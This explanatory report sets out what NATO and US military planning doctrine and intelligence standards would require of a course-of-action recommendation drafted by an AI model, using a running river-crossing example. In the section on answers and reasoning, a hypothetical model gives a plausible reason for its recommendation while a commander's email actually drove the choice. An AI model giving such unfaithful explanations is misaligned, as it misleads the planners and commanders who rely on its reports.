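# What Military Staff Doctrine Would Require to Justify an AI-Generated Course of Action

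## What is a course of action recommendation, and what part does AI now play in it?

A course of action (COA) is an option for carrying out a mission. Before a sizable operation, a military staff usually prepares several, tests and compares them, and gives the commander a course of action recommendation, saying which one the staff would choose and why. The commander then decides, and that decision guides the detailed plan. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write both courses of action and the reasons for them.

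### Commanders, staffs and their options

A commander is the officer who has authority to direct a military force and answers for what it does. The staff are the officers and specialists who gather information, develop options and advise. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that staffs exist because no one person can absorb the shifting intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply constraints that bear on a decision while further decisions keep arriving. Armies therefore divide the work among sections, so that an intelligence section follows the enemy and a logistics section follows fuel and ammunition. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated record of the facts, assumptions, conclusions and recommendations in its field. Richards and Arrington call this the basic unit of staff work because it is where a section turns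 raw information into a judgement that a commander can use.

The U.S. Army's *FM 101-5* (1997), a staff manual that the Army has since replaced, listed making recommendations among the duties common to staff officers, along with informing the commander, keeping estimates, preparing orders and monitoring how units carry them out.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines a course of action (COA) as "an option that will accomplish or contribute to the accomplishment of a mission", and adds that a detailed plan is developed from it. A COA sets out which forces will do what, in which order and over what ground. Suppose a brigade has orders to get its tanks across a river by dawn on Thursday. One COA sends the main force over a northern bridge while a smaller force feigns a crossing in the south. Another sends the main force through a southern ford at night.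 Both are detailed enough for a commander to choose between them, but neither is a plan yet because nobody has worked out the march timings or the fuel deliveries.

The recommendation adds a preference and the reasons for it. The commander need not follow it. Under NATO doctrine, the commander draws on personal experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice, and may accept a COA, accept it with changes, merge it with another or tell the staff to develop a new one.

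### The seven steps

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step method that starts when a mission arrives and ends with orders. FM 101-5 named the seven steps in 1997, and they have changed little since. In 2022 the Army gave planning a separate manual, FM 5-0, which it introduced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

1. Receipt of mission: a higher headquarters sends a task, and the staff collects the maps, orders and estimates it will need and works out how much time it has.
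2. Mission analysis: the staff establishes what the task demands, which facts bear on it, what it must assume and what limits apply.
3. COA development: the staff devises several options, and repairs or drops any that fail basic tests of viability.
4. COA analysis: the staff wargames each option, playing it through move by move against what the enemy might do.
5. COA comparison: the staff weighs the options on common criteria, often in a table called a decision matrix, and settles on one to recommend.
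6. COA approval: the staff presents its recommendation in a decision briefing, and the commander chooses.
7. Orders production: the staff turns the choice into orders for subordinate units.

Joint headquarters, which direct forces from more than one service, use similar sequences. NATO's also has seven activities, which match the Army's almost one for one: planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA validation and comparison, the commander's COA decision, and operation plan development. The main difference is scale. NATO wrote its doctrine chiefly for the operational level, where headquarters plan whole campaigns, so the last activity produces a concept of operations and then a full operation plan, whereas an Army brigade would issue an order. US joint planning also has seven steps, with very similar names.

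### Answers, reasoning and reasons

A language model is an AI system trained first to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of writing, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. It writes an answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Given a mission, a description of the ground and a list of units, it can write a COA in the format that staff officers expect.

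Many current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the river crossing, it might list the possible sites, estimate how long each would take and rule one out. Because later text depends on earlier text, the chain of thought can help produce the answer. A post-hoc rationale is an explanation the model writes after it has answered, such as when an officer asks why the ford is better than the bridge. The model generates this explanation as new text, by the same process of prediction.

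An explanation of either kind is correct if its claims about the world are true and support the recommendation, plausible if the reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. People easily confuse these properties, but an explanation can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose a model recommends a ford on the southern route and explains that the northern bridge cannot bear a tank. Its prompt includes an email in which the commander mentions liking the southern route, and without that email the model would have recommended the bridge. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, even if the bridge is too weak. If engineers have strengthened the bridge since the last survey, the explanation is also incorrect. It would still be plausible, and a tired planner may believe it, because weak bridges are a familiar reason for choosing another route.

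Now suppose there is no email. The survey gives the bridge's limit as 70,000 kilograms, but the model treats the figure as pounds. That makes the limit about 32 tonnes, too little for a modern main battle tank, so the model picks the ford and shows this calculation in its explanation. The explanation is faithful but incorrect, and it is not plausible because any engineer who reads it will see the error.

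An explanation can also be correct without being convincing or reflecting what led to the answer. Suppose the email is back in the prompt and again determines the answer, but the explanation cites an upstream dam that lowers the river every Wednesday night and makes the ford passable. The claim is true and the reason is good, but the operations officer finds it far-fetched, and it played no part in producing the answer.

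A staff can check correctness by sending someone to look at the bridge or by calling the dam. Faithfulness is harder to check because the evidence is in the model rather than at the river. For example, someone could remove the email and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Where AI now enters staff work

AI reaches the staff by two routes. Some systems produce options for a commander, and others help people to find, summarise and draft documents.

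The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is one of the option-producing systems. It uses AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Department's chief AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The release concentrates on targeting, but MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported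 that the Department also intends the agents to support operational planning. The release does not specify what an "option" contains. A staff would have far more to justify if it is a full COA than if it is a choice of weapon for a target somebody has already picked.

The same ambiguity affects the Maven Smart System, which is older and much more widely used. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative, and is built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. A separate algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them, and the user compares these by time, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's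 chief AI officer, was referring to this narrower task of matching aircraft or weapons to targets when he said in March 2026 that Maven had gone from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action".

Language models extend Maven towards broader planning. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for the project, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible COAs. CSIS also cites a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed COAs, but the scenario illustrated planned features. The public evidence is thus much stronger for Maven's use in targeting than for its use in generating whole COAs. According to CSIS, Palantir describes its software as able to run on various companies' language models, and the Pentagon has moved to replace the one Maven had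 relied on, Anthropic's Claude. The model could therefore change while the planner's screen stays the same, which would make it harder to account for an output.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In August 2025 the Marine Corps bought unlimited access for a list of commands over the military's secret-level network. From 1 October 2026 it extended access to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands covered, which now include the reserves, on whichever networks they may use. The official message, quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), describes a government-owned platform that integrates "strategic, operational, and tactical data". NATO's own Maven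 system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). None of these figures measures how many planners ask Maven for a COA.

The Army is experimenting more directly with COA-GPT, a system its research laboratory built to generate and compare options. The laboratory took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The Army calls it a scientific platform, so it is further from everyday use than Maven. A later section covers how such systems have performed.

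Document work mostly happens on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general-purpose chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok chatbot in August 2026. By September it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Troops and civilian staff use it for controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret). An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the tasks that ChatGPT Mil supports. The classification limit probably keeps most live operation plans off the portal for now, although the Marine Corps expects versions on more secure networks.

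The U.S. Marine Corps' *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026), a service-wide message, requires users to verify all output from these AI tools before official use, because it may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Users remain accountable for anything they produce with it.

The same chatbot can draft documents or generate options, depending on what the user asks for. It is drafting when an officer asks it to correct the grammar of a briefing, and generating options when the officer asks for three ways to cross a river. In an intermediate case, the staff chooses a COA and then asks a model to write up the reasons. The staff has made the choice, but the rationale may contain considerations that nobody on the staff weighed.

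AI could also be used in work that comes before the COA. Richards and Arrington would begin with the running estimates, where they think large staffs spend much of their time refining information. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They warn that a staff that is cut too far may not survive the loss of a network link or a section chief. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied two other uses, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties, and found that the main obstacle was access to data rather than software. Individual units keep much of the data such tools need in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and the resulting gaps also affect an AI-generated COA.

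### What doctrine can require

Doctrine is the written principles that guide how armed forces act. Under NATO's definition, it is "authoritative but requires judgement in application", and the US definition uses nearly the same words. NATO's planning policy, a series of Military Committee documents, is prescriptive and directs how the alliance initiates, approves and revises plans. Its planning doctrine is descriptive and supplies common terms and procedures. The member nations have agreed to use the doctrine, but NATO intends it primarily as guidance for commanders and their staffs.

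A doctrinal requirement is therefore a professional expectation more than a legal rule. A staff that skips the wargame for lack of time breaks no law by doing so, and NATO asks for wargaming only when time permits. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement bind the staff separately. The expectation still has force because officers learn the process at staff college and rehearse it on exercises, and a commander will assume that the staff did the work behind a recommendation. Some requirements are worded firmly. For example, a COA that fails any of NATO's viability tests, and that the staff cannot repair, should not go to the commander.

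Those tests apply to a COA whether a person or a machine drafted it. NATO issued the current edition in June 2026, the same month the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Under an annex on future planning, planners should consider where and how far to use AI in decision-making. The planning process was developed around people, who can explain their assumptions, rerun a calculation and answer a commander's questions. A language model can supply text for each of these purposes, but the text may be correct, plausible, faithful or none of these. Could a staff brief a machine's recommendation and meet the standard it applies to its own recommendations?

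## What must a staff show before it recommends a course of action?

A staff justifies a COA in stages and does most of the work before comparing options. It must establish the facts, state its assumptions, confirm that each option could work, and wargame each one against an enemy. US and NATO manuals describe these stages similarly, though they sometimes use different names for the same test.

NATO's planning doctrine, AJP-5, is the newest of them, with Edition B in effect since 17 June 2026. The UK posted the NATO text two days later and intends to republish it with national elements, so British staffs may eventually work from a slightly different version.

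US Army staffs use FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which replaced the planning chapters of a 2014 manual. Some commercial sites also list a November 2024 edition, but the Army's tests of a course of action seem not to have changed. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired major who has taught the military decision-making process, gives the usual five: a course of action must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete.

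Headquarters that command forces from several services use JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, whose best-known edition dates from December 2020. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page describes joint doctrine as official advice and calls the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations". The Marine Corps has its own manual, MCWP 5-10, which sets out a planning process with six steps, compared with the Army's seven.

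### Facts and assumptions

NATO sets out the reasoning from facts to action in three columns. The first holds a factor, which is a known fact that matters to the operation. The second holds a deduction, which explains why the fact matters, and the third holds a conclusion, which names something to do or investigate. In NATO's example, the factor is that the available seaports can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduces that the ports are inadequate for deploying heavy forces quickly. It concludes that it should send troops ahead to expand the ports, agree with the host nation on their use and prepare alternatives.

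This layout lets a reader challenge one link in the reasoning at a time. An engineer may know that the port has a new quay. A transport officer may accept the port's limits but say that the heavy units could come by rail. If the staff had written only "send engineers to the port", neither would know what to correct.

Many of the facts come from the staff sections' running estimates. According to Brender, information about friendly forces feeds these estimates, and planners use them to determine what resources they have. Errors in the estimates therefore carry over into the COA. Suppose the engineers' estimate lists six working bridging vehicles, but two broke down overnight. A COA that needs all six will fail whether an officer or a language model drafted it. A model without access to the estimate may also write a believable number where an officer would have left a blank. Separate intelligence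 standards govern how sure the staff must be of its claims about the enemy.

Some gaps remain no matter how diligent the staff is. The Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* warns that all planning rests on imperfect knowledge and assumptions about the future. An assumption is a statement the staff treats as true, without proof, so that it can continue planning.

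NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Army doctrine similarly requires an assumption to be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning that the staff cannot plan without it. The staff of the brigade at the river may assume that the water will stay at its usual seasonal level if no forecast is available and every crossing plan depends on the depth. If the staff can get the answer by calling the dam upstream, the assumption is unnecessary and they should call.

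To keep assumptions realistic, NATO also forbids staffs to assume away an enemy capability or to credit their own side with unrealistic strength or success. The northern bridge is within range of the enemy's artillery, so the brigade's planners cannot simply assume that the artillery will stay silent.

NATO also treats each assumption as a possible source of risk. If one proves false, the staff needs a branch, an alternative plan for changed circumstances. The staff can watch for this only if it has already identified the assumption. Identifying assumptions is particularly difficult when a language model wrote the COA. A timetable that moves ten tanks an hour through a ford depends on a firm riverbed and no breakdowns, even if the text mentions neither. An officer can ask the model to list its assumptions, but the list is also generated text and may leave some out. The staff still has to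 work through the COA and find what must be true for it to succeed.

### The commander's guidance

The commander takes part well before the final choice. Under NATO doctrine, the commander validates the mission analysis and so takes ownership of the mission, the objectives, the enemy COAs that the staff will plan against and overall risk management. The commander then issues planning guidance, which should specify the enemy actions to consider, broadly describe the COAs the commander wants and set the criteria for choosing one. In an emergency, the commander can tell the staff to develop a single COA.

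Setting the criteria early makes it harder for planners to pick ones that favour the option they already like. The safeguard is imperfect, because the commander may change the criteria after seeing the first rough COAs. NATO considers it critical that the staff review the criteria at that point and discuss them with the commander as necessary.

A planner who asks a chatbot for the "best" crossing without giving it the commander's criteria will get an answer based on unstated criteria. The model might choose the fastest crossing when the commander cares most about preserving the bridging vehicles. Its reasons could then be true and well argued but irrelevant to the decision.

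### The five viability tests

The staff describes each course of action in broad terms, then applies the viability tests. Each of the four manuals uses five tests, which check nearly the same things under different names.

| Question | NATO | US Army and Marine Corps | US joint doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance? | Suitability | Suitable | Adequate |
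| Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it is likely to have? | Feasibility | Feasible | Feasible |
| Are the likely gains worth the expected costs? | Acceptability | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Does it differ enough from the other COAs to allow a real comparison? | Exclusivity | Distinguishable | Distinguishable |
| Does it cover who, what, when, where, why and, in outline, how? | Completeness and compliance | Complete | Complete |

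**Suitability** is whether a COA accomplishes the mission. A night crossing that gets the infantry over the river by dawn but leaves the tanks behind is unsuitable, because the brigade's orders are to move the tanks. Brender proposes that a COA is suitable once it has reduced the risks enough for the friendly force to be more likely to win than lose. NATO sets no such threshold.

According to Brender, a COA fails the test of **feasibility** if it needs more resources than the force has or can get. Simple arithmetic often shows this. For example, if 90 tanks must use a ford that takes ten an hour, the crossing lasts nine hours, which is too long for a COA that depends on eight hours of darkness.

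To test **acceptability**, NATO weighs a course of action's gains against the forces deployed, resources spent, casualties, collateral effects, impact on society and likely media reaction. Brender's own planning method leaves this test out. He wants planners to work with risks they can measure, such as enemy vehicles or litres of fuel, and avoid unmeasurable ones such as public sentiment. That makes his calculations easier, but it omits much of what NATO considers. Software can estimate casualties, but somebody must still judge whether the crossing is worth them.

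**Exclusivity** means that COAs must differ enough to give the commander a real choice. Two COAs that both send the main force over the northern bridge, one an hour later than the other, are really one. Brender advises looking for more than one way to counter each risk. For instance, one COA could suppress enemy air defences with artillery while another uses deception to draw their attention elsewhere. Planners who ask a model for three COAs should check for differences of this kind, because the model can present the same scheme three times with different titles and wording.

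**Completeness** is probably the easiest test for a language model to pass, since it mostly concerns what the text contains. NATO adds a test of compliance, which takes more judgement because it concerns whether the COA applies allied joint doctrine appropriately.

NATO requires a staff to repair or reject a flawed option, so the staff can brief the night crossing only if the engineers find a second lane through the ford. A system that sends options to a commander within seconds, as the Pentagon describes Agent Network, leaves the staff little time for such tests unless the software applies some of them itself.

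The staff then assesses how likely and how damaging each identified risk is in every phase of the surviving COAs. Before developing these COAs in detail, it shows them to the commander, who can drop, add or change options.

### Wargaming

A COA needs far more detail than a chatbot's one-page proposal before it is ready to wargame. NATO asks for a description of each phase, a timeline, a draft plan for monitoring risks and a synchronisation matrix, which shows what each part of the force does and when. Staff from every specialism examine the COA, and subordinate commands advise on the forces required. An officer working alone with a model would not have their contributions.

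A wargame proceeds in cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. Suppose the brigade is testing the COA that uses the northern bridge. In the friendly action, the main force approaches the bridge while a smaller one feigns a crossing in the south. The officer playing the enemy reacts by ignoring the feint and shelling the road to the bridge. The friendly side tries to counter with its own artillery and discovers that the guns are out of range. The staff can correct this flaw by moving the guns forward before the operation begins.

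After each cycle, the players stop to assess the result. Specialists and liaison officers from the subordinate commands give their views, a referee decides the conclusions, and scribes update the record of risks and necessary changes. The next cycle starts from that result. In the example, the guns now have to use the same road as the tanks, so the next cycle may reveal a traffic jam.

Ideally, the staff plays each friendly COA against both the enemy's most likely COA and its most dangerous one. The first is what intelligence officers expect the enemy to do, and the second is what would do the most harm. Three friendly COAs therefore require six games. NATO acknowledges that this takes time and people.

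Staffs can save time by choosing what to wargame, and NATO offers three methods. Playing phase by phase follows how people naturally think, but players may get lost in tactical detail. Playing only the activities that create decisive conditions, the situations on which success depends, takes less time but may neglect the enemy's most likely or most dangerous COA. Playing one area at a time suits large regions but shows less of how the areas affect one another. The Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, illustrates similar shortcuts, including a "box" method that concentrates on one critical area, such as a crossing site. A staff that reports a wargame result should therefore explain which method it used and which enemy COAs it played.

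According to NATO, the results of even a thorough wargame "do not validate or invalidate a COA", and the staff should treat them as data points about risk and opportunity. The real value of a wargame, in NATO's view, is that it helps the commander and staff picture the operation and understand what the enemy could do.

Suppose software wargames the bridge COA 1,000 times and reports success in 830 of them. That figure does not establish that the COA is viable, and 300 successes would not by themselves rule it out. The staff may learn more from the 170 failures. If most of them begin with shelling on the same stretch of road, the staff knows what to fix. If the software reports only the percentage, the staff loses most of the benefit of wargaming.

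NATO defines wargames as representations of conflict in which people make decisions and deal with the consequences. Under that definition, software that plays both sides by itself is running a simulation rather than a wargame. NATO treats simulations as part of operational analysis, which can support a wargame. It warns that such models simplify reality, that their results depend on the quality of the starting figures, and that those results are only one factor to consider.

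The figures a wargame starts from can be weak. In *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, criticises US doctrine, as set out in the Army's 2014 manual, for having no formal method of estimating combat power, the fighting strength of each side, even though the estimate heavily influences who wins a wargame. Under that manual, planners were to "make a rough estimate of force ratios" and then compare one side's strengths with the other's weaknesses. People running a wargame by hand also rely on a rough estimate, but they can argue about it. A programmer has to turn it into numbers, and an officer who sees only the final score may not realise how rough those numbers were.

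### Comparing the options

The staff uses wargame results when it compares courses of action (COAs). NATO asks it to rate how well each one performed against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous COAs, and to indicate the expected effectiveness, cost and risk in each case. The staff also compares the advantages and disadvantages of its own COAs, measures each COA against the commander's selection criteria and updates its risk assessment.

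The commander chooses how the staff compares COAs. The staff can write a narrative, label each COA good, medium or bad, give it a number or put the options in rank order. In every case, it should apply the same criteria with the same weights to every COA. It then recommends the one with the highest probability of success among those that keep losses and use of resources acceptable and fit the commander's attitude to risk. The staff might therefore reject a crossing with a 90 per cent chance of success in favour of one with an 80 per cent chance if the first would use up the brigade's reserves.

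Brender would make the comparison more numerical. He uses two to four of the most serious risks as criteria, gives risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force, and selects the COA that most reduces the weighted total. He says the result depends on good data. A staff that followed his method would have a clear rationale, but it would need to add the political and social consequences that the method leaves out.

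He also gives a practical reason to take the losing COAs seriously. Because they could have worked, they can become branch plans if circumstances change, or convincing deception plans. If the brigade crosses at the northern bridge, for example, it can believably feign an attack at the rejected southern ford.

### The decision briefing

By the time of the decision briefing, NATO expects the staff to have a prioritised set of COAs, a recommended COA and a rationale for selecting it. The staff usually presents the recommendation in person but may put it in writing. It updates the commander on the situation and the assumptions behind the COAs, then presents the COA comparison and the results of the analysis and wargaming, with important supporting information. The briefing should be short but detailed enough to show the commander where to focus. Under Army doctrine, the staff also briefs the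 results of its running estimates and the advantages, disadvantages and risks of every COA.

NATO does not define the selection rationale any further, but the surrounding steps suggest what a useful one would contain: how the COA meets the commander's criteria, how it fared against the enemy, what losses and resources it would involve, and which risks remain. If a staff favors a COA because "the ford offers surprise," it must also justify the recommendation by explaining why surprise matters more in this operation than the bridge's greater capacity, and what happens if the enemy sees the tanks coming.

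The commander brings a separate view to the briefing. Before the decision, NATO requires the commander's personal analysis, which is where the selection criteria came from. The commander also asks subordinate commanders for advice, especially when time is short. A commander who simply approved the top option on a machine-generated list would be deciding without that analysis or advice.

Under NATO guidance, the commander should also give reasons for the decision, including for accepting its risks. If the brigade commander chooses the northern bridge despite the artillery threat, he or she should tell the staff why the threat is tolerable. The staff then checks the COA's acceptability a final time, refines it and writes a brief statement of it in plain language. Subordinate commands plan from the directive that follows.

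### How practice falls short

Staffs do not always work this way. Brender has seen planners treat the selection of a course of action as redundant because they are used to producing the one the commander has directed, "with two throwaways". The staff then goes through a comparison whose result everyone already knows. Brender's account is based on his teaching experience, not a survey, so it does not establish how common the habit is. Language models could make the problem worse, because a chatbot can write two respectable-looking alternatives in a minute, a task that used to take a staff some effort.

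Richards and Arrington report an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need. A commander in that position can still choose an option, but will struggle to compare the staff's advice with their own estimate or to explain which risks they are accepting.

A fair assessment of AI should therefore compare it with the work of real staffs, who cut corners, as well as with the manuals. Otherwise a model could look inadequate for not meeting a requirement that tired officers also neglect. But these shortcuts do not lower the standard. A staff that wargames only its favourite COA has less evidence for its recommendation, whether the COA came from an officer or a machine.

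### Rules for machine-generated options

NATO's sections on developing, analysing, comparing and choosing COAs contain no rule for machine-generated ones. The annex on future planning lists AI only among the matters for information planners to consider, and sets no test for its output. It also calls for cyberspace planners to identify weaknesses in multinational automated systems, including their exposure to data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a system depends on. NATO's caution about simulations is more useful to a staff, because it limits how far the staff can rely on a computer's results.

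In US doctrine, the 2020 edition of JP 5-0 and the 2022 edition of FM 5-0 came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there was little reason for them to cover language models that draft COAs. The Marine Corps' instruction to verify all AI output before official use applies to planners too, but it governs use of the tools and does not replace the tests in a planning manual.

Joint doctrine may now change faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), a manual on developing joint doctrine, introduced "emerging practices", a "futures chapter", a 300-day revision process and a 100-day process for smaller changes. Doctrine writers could use these to add guidance on AI sooner.

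The decision sections of NATO doctrine do not specifically require the staff to tell the commander that a model drafted an option, or to record the prompt and the model's version. A commander who wants this information can ask for it in the planning guidance.

Taken together, the manuals set ten requirements. The first nine fall mainly on the staff, and the last on the commander.

1. **Facts:** Separate what the staff knows from what it infers, and show how each conclusion follows.
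2. **Running estimates:** Base the COA on current information from the staff sections responsible for it.
3. **Assumptions:** Use only assumptions that are logical, realistic and necessary, identify the risks they create and plan for the possibility that they are false.
4. **Guidance:** Develop and judge the COA against the mission and the commander's selection criteria.
5. **Viability:** Confirm that the COA is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinct from the alternatives and complete. Repair or reject it if it fails any test.
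6. **Risk:** Assess the likelihood and impact of the identified risks in every phase.
7. **Wargaming:** When time permits, play the COA against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous COAs, record the weaknesses and correct them.
8. **Comparison:** Apply the same criteria and weights to every COA.
9. **Recommendation:** Brief the preferred COA with a selection rationale, the assumptions, the wargame results and the remaining risks.
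10. **Decision:** Weigh the recommendation against a personal estimate, choose a COA, and explain the choice and the risks accepted.

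## What standard of evidence applies to the facts and forecasts behind it?

Planning manuals tell a staff to separate what it knows from what it infers, but give little guidance on how sure it must be of either. US intelligence analysts have had stricter written standards since 2007 for the kind of claim the brigade's planners make when they write that enemy guns can reach the northern bridge, or that the enemy will probably shell it.

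### The US analytic standards

According to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), the standards followed a faulty 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity and quality of finished analysis.

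The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments cover annual training and the ombuds who hears complaints of bias. According to ODNI's public summary, *IC Analytic Standards*, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023.

Under ICD 203, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which require analysts to:

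1. Describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements.
3. Distinguish information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternatives.
5. Address what matters to the customer, and the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether and why a judgement has changed.
8. Make accurate judgements.
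9. Use visual information where it helps.

If a staff separated information from judgement when writing up its river crossing, it would label the claim that the enemy's reserve will stay in the south as a judgement. The information behind it would be a drone sighting of the reserve's vehicles on Tuesday, and the assumption would be that the enemy believes the feint. An analyst should state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what happens to the judgement if that assumption is false. Where appropriate, the analyst should also name indicators that would change the judgement, such as the reserve's fuel trucks heading north. A language model can run the information, assumption and judgement together in one smooth sentence, which will probably read better than the analyst's version.

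Under the accuracy standard, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model that answers every question about the enemy with "it depends" therefore does not meet the standard.

Human analysts do not always meet the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade. The complaint concerned tradecraft and political bias, not whether forecasts came true, so these numbers are not an error rate for forecasts.

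### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst who expresses likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms, which ICD 203 ties to percentages.

| Usual term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
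| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the topic.

Suppose sixty years of records show that the river floods in this particular week about every second year. An analyst can then say with high confidence that the chance of a flood is roughly even. Now suppose a single prisoner reports that the enemy plans to withdraw. The analyst may judge a withdrawal likely but have low confidence, because the prisoner could be lying or have outdated information. A patrol looking for signs of withdrawal could quickly change this estimate, whereas more old records would hardly change the flood estimate.

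ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule, and a hurried reader might remember only "high" and "attack". An analyst would write that an attack is unlikely. A separate sentence would then explain that confidence is high because several independent sources report that the enemy's guns are short of ammunition.

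A planner can easily get a model to use the approved words by pasting the table into the prompt, but it is harder to ensure that the output uses them with their defined meanings. If a model attaches "90 per cent sure" to a forecast of withdrawal, the reader may not be able to tell whether the figure describes the chance of a withdrawal or the strength of the evidence.

### Sources and grades

ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote should lead to the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. A source descriptor explains factors that affect the source's quality, such as its age, access to the facts, motives and the possibility of deception.

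ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the source base, including which sources matter most and where they conflict. If a source could disappear, as a web post or chat transcript might, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. As worded, the rule would cover a chatbot exchange that an analyst cites, although ODNI wrote the rule long before such exchanges were common.

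Military intelligence grades individual reports with a letter from A to F for the source's record and a number from 1 to 6 for the report itself. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code* dates the system to 1939, when the head of British naval intelligence needed a way to evaluate a large volume of incoming reports. NATO later standardised it. In the US Army version reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an A source has a history of complete reliability, an E source has a history of invalid information, and F means that nobody knows enough to judge the source. A report gets a 1 if independent sources confirm it.

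The letter for the source and the number for the information may not match. If an unknown farmer reports tanks in a wood and a drone then films them, the report rates F1. A trusted agent's report might rate A5 if it conflicts with everything else.

A language model can drop a report's grade without anyone noticing, for example by turning a doubtful C4 report into the flat statement that the enemy has moved its guns. If two models summarise the same report, a reader may also mistake the repetition for the independent confirmation that a rating of 1 requires.

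### Whom the rules bind

ICD 203 governs the analytic products of the US intelligence community, including those of the armed services' intelligence arms. ODNI says this community makes no policy recommendations. A planning staff exists largely to make recommendations, and a COA is not an intelligence product. The directive therefore applies to a national agency's estimate of the enemy's artillery, but not to the COA that a brigade builds on it.

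The brigade's own intelligence section lies somewhere in between, though service manuals bring the standards closer to it. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4*, has an appendix on analytic standards and a chapter that works through an enemy attack. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 14-401* refers its readers to ICD 203. Practice may lag behind the manuals. *The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks article from about 2020, argued that the Army had not adopted the standards because many people wrongly thought they applied only to strategic analysis. The Army had already published its appendix by then, so the article is probably most reliable as an account of what analysts did.

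ICD 206 is narrower. It covers only the types of product that agencies have put on a central list, which is unlikely to include a brigade's running estimate. Even for listed products, an agency that lacks time during a crisis or a unit-level military operation may publish first and add the sources within 30 days, a deadline that would fall weeks after the brigade had crossed the river.

Neither directive covers facts about the staff's own side, such as the engineers' count of working bridging vehicles. Planning doctrine leaves the sourcing of these facts to the responsible section, but someone can check the engineers' figure by counting the vehicles.

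A planning staff could still adopt the intelligence standards voluntarily. In the planning guidance, the commander could ask that every forecast about the enemy include a likelihood term, a separate statement of confidence and the graded reports that support it.

### Official rules for AI in analysis

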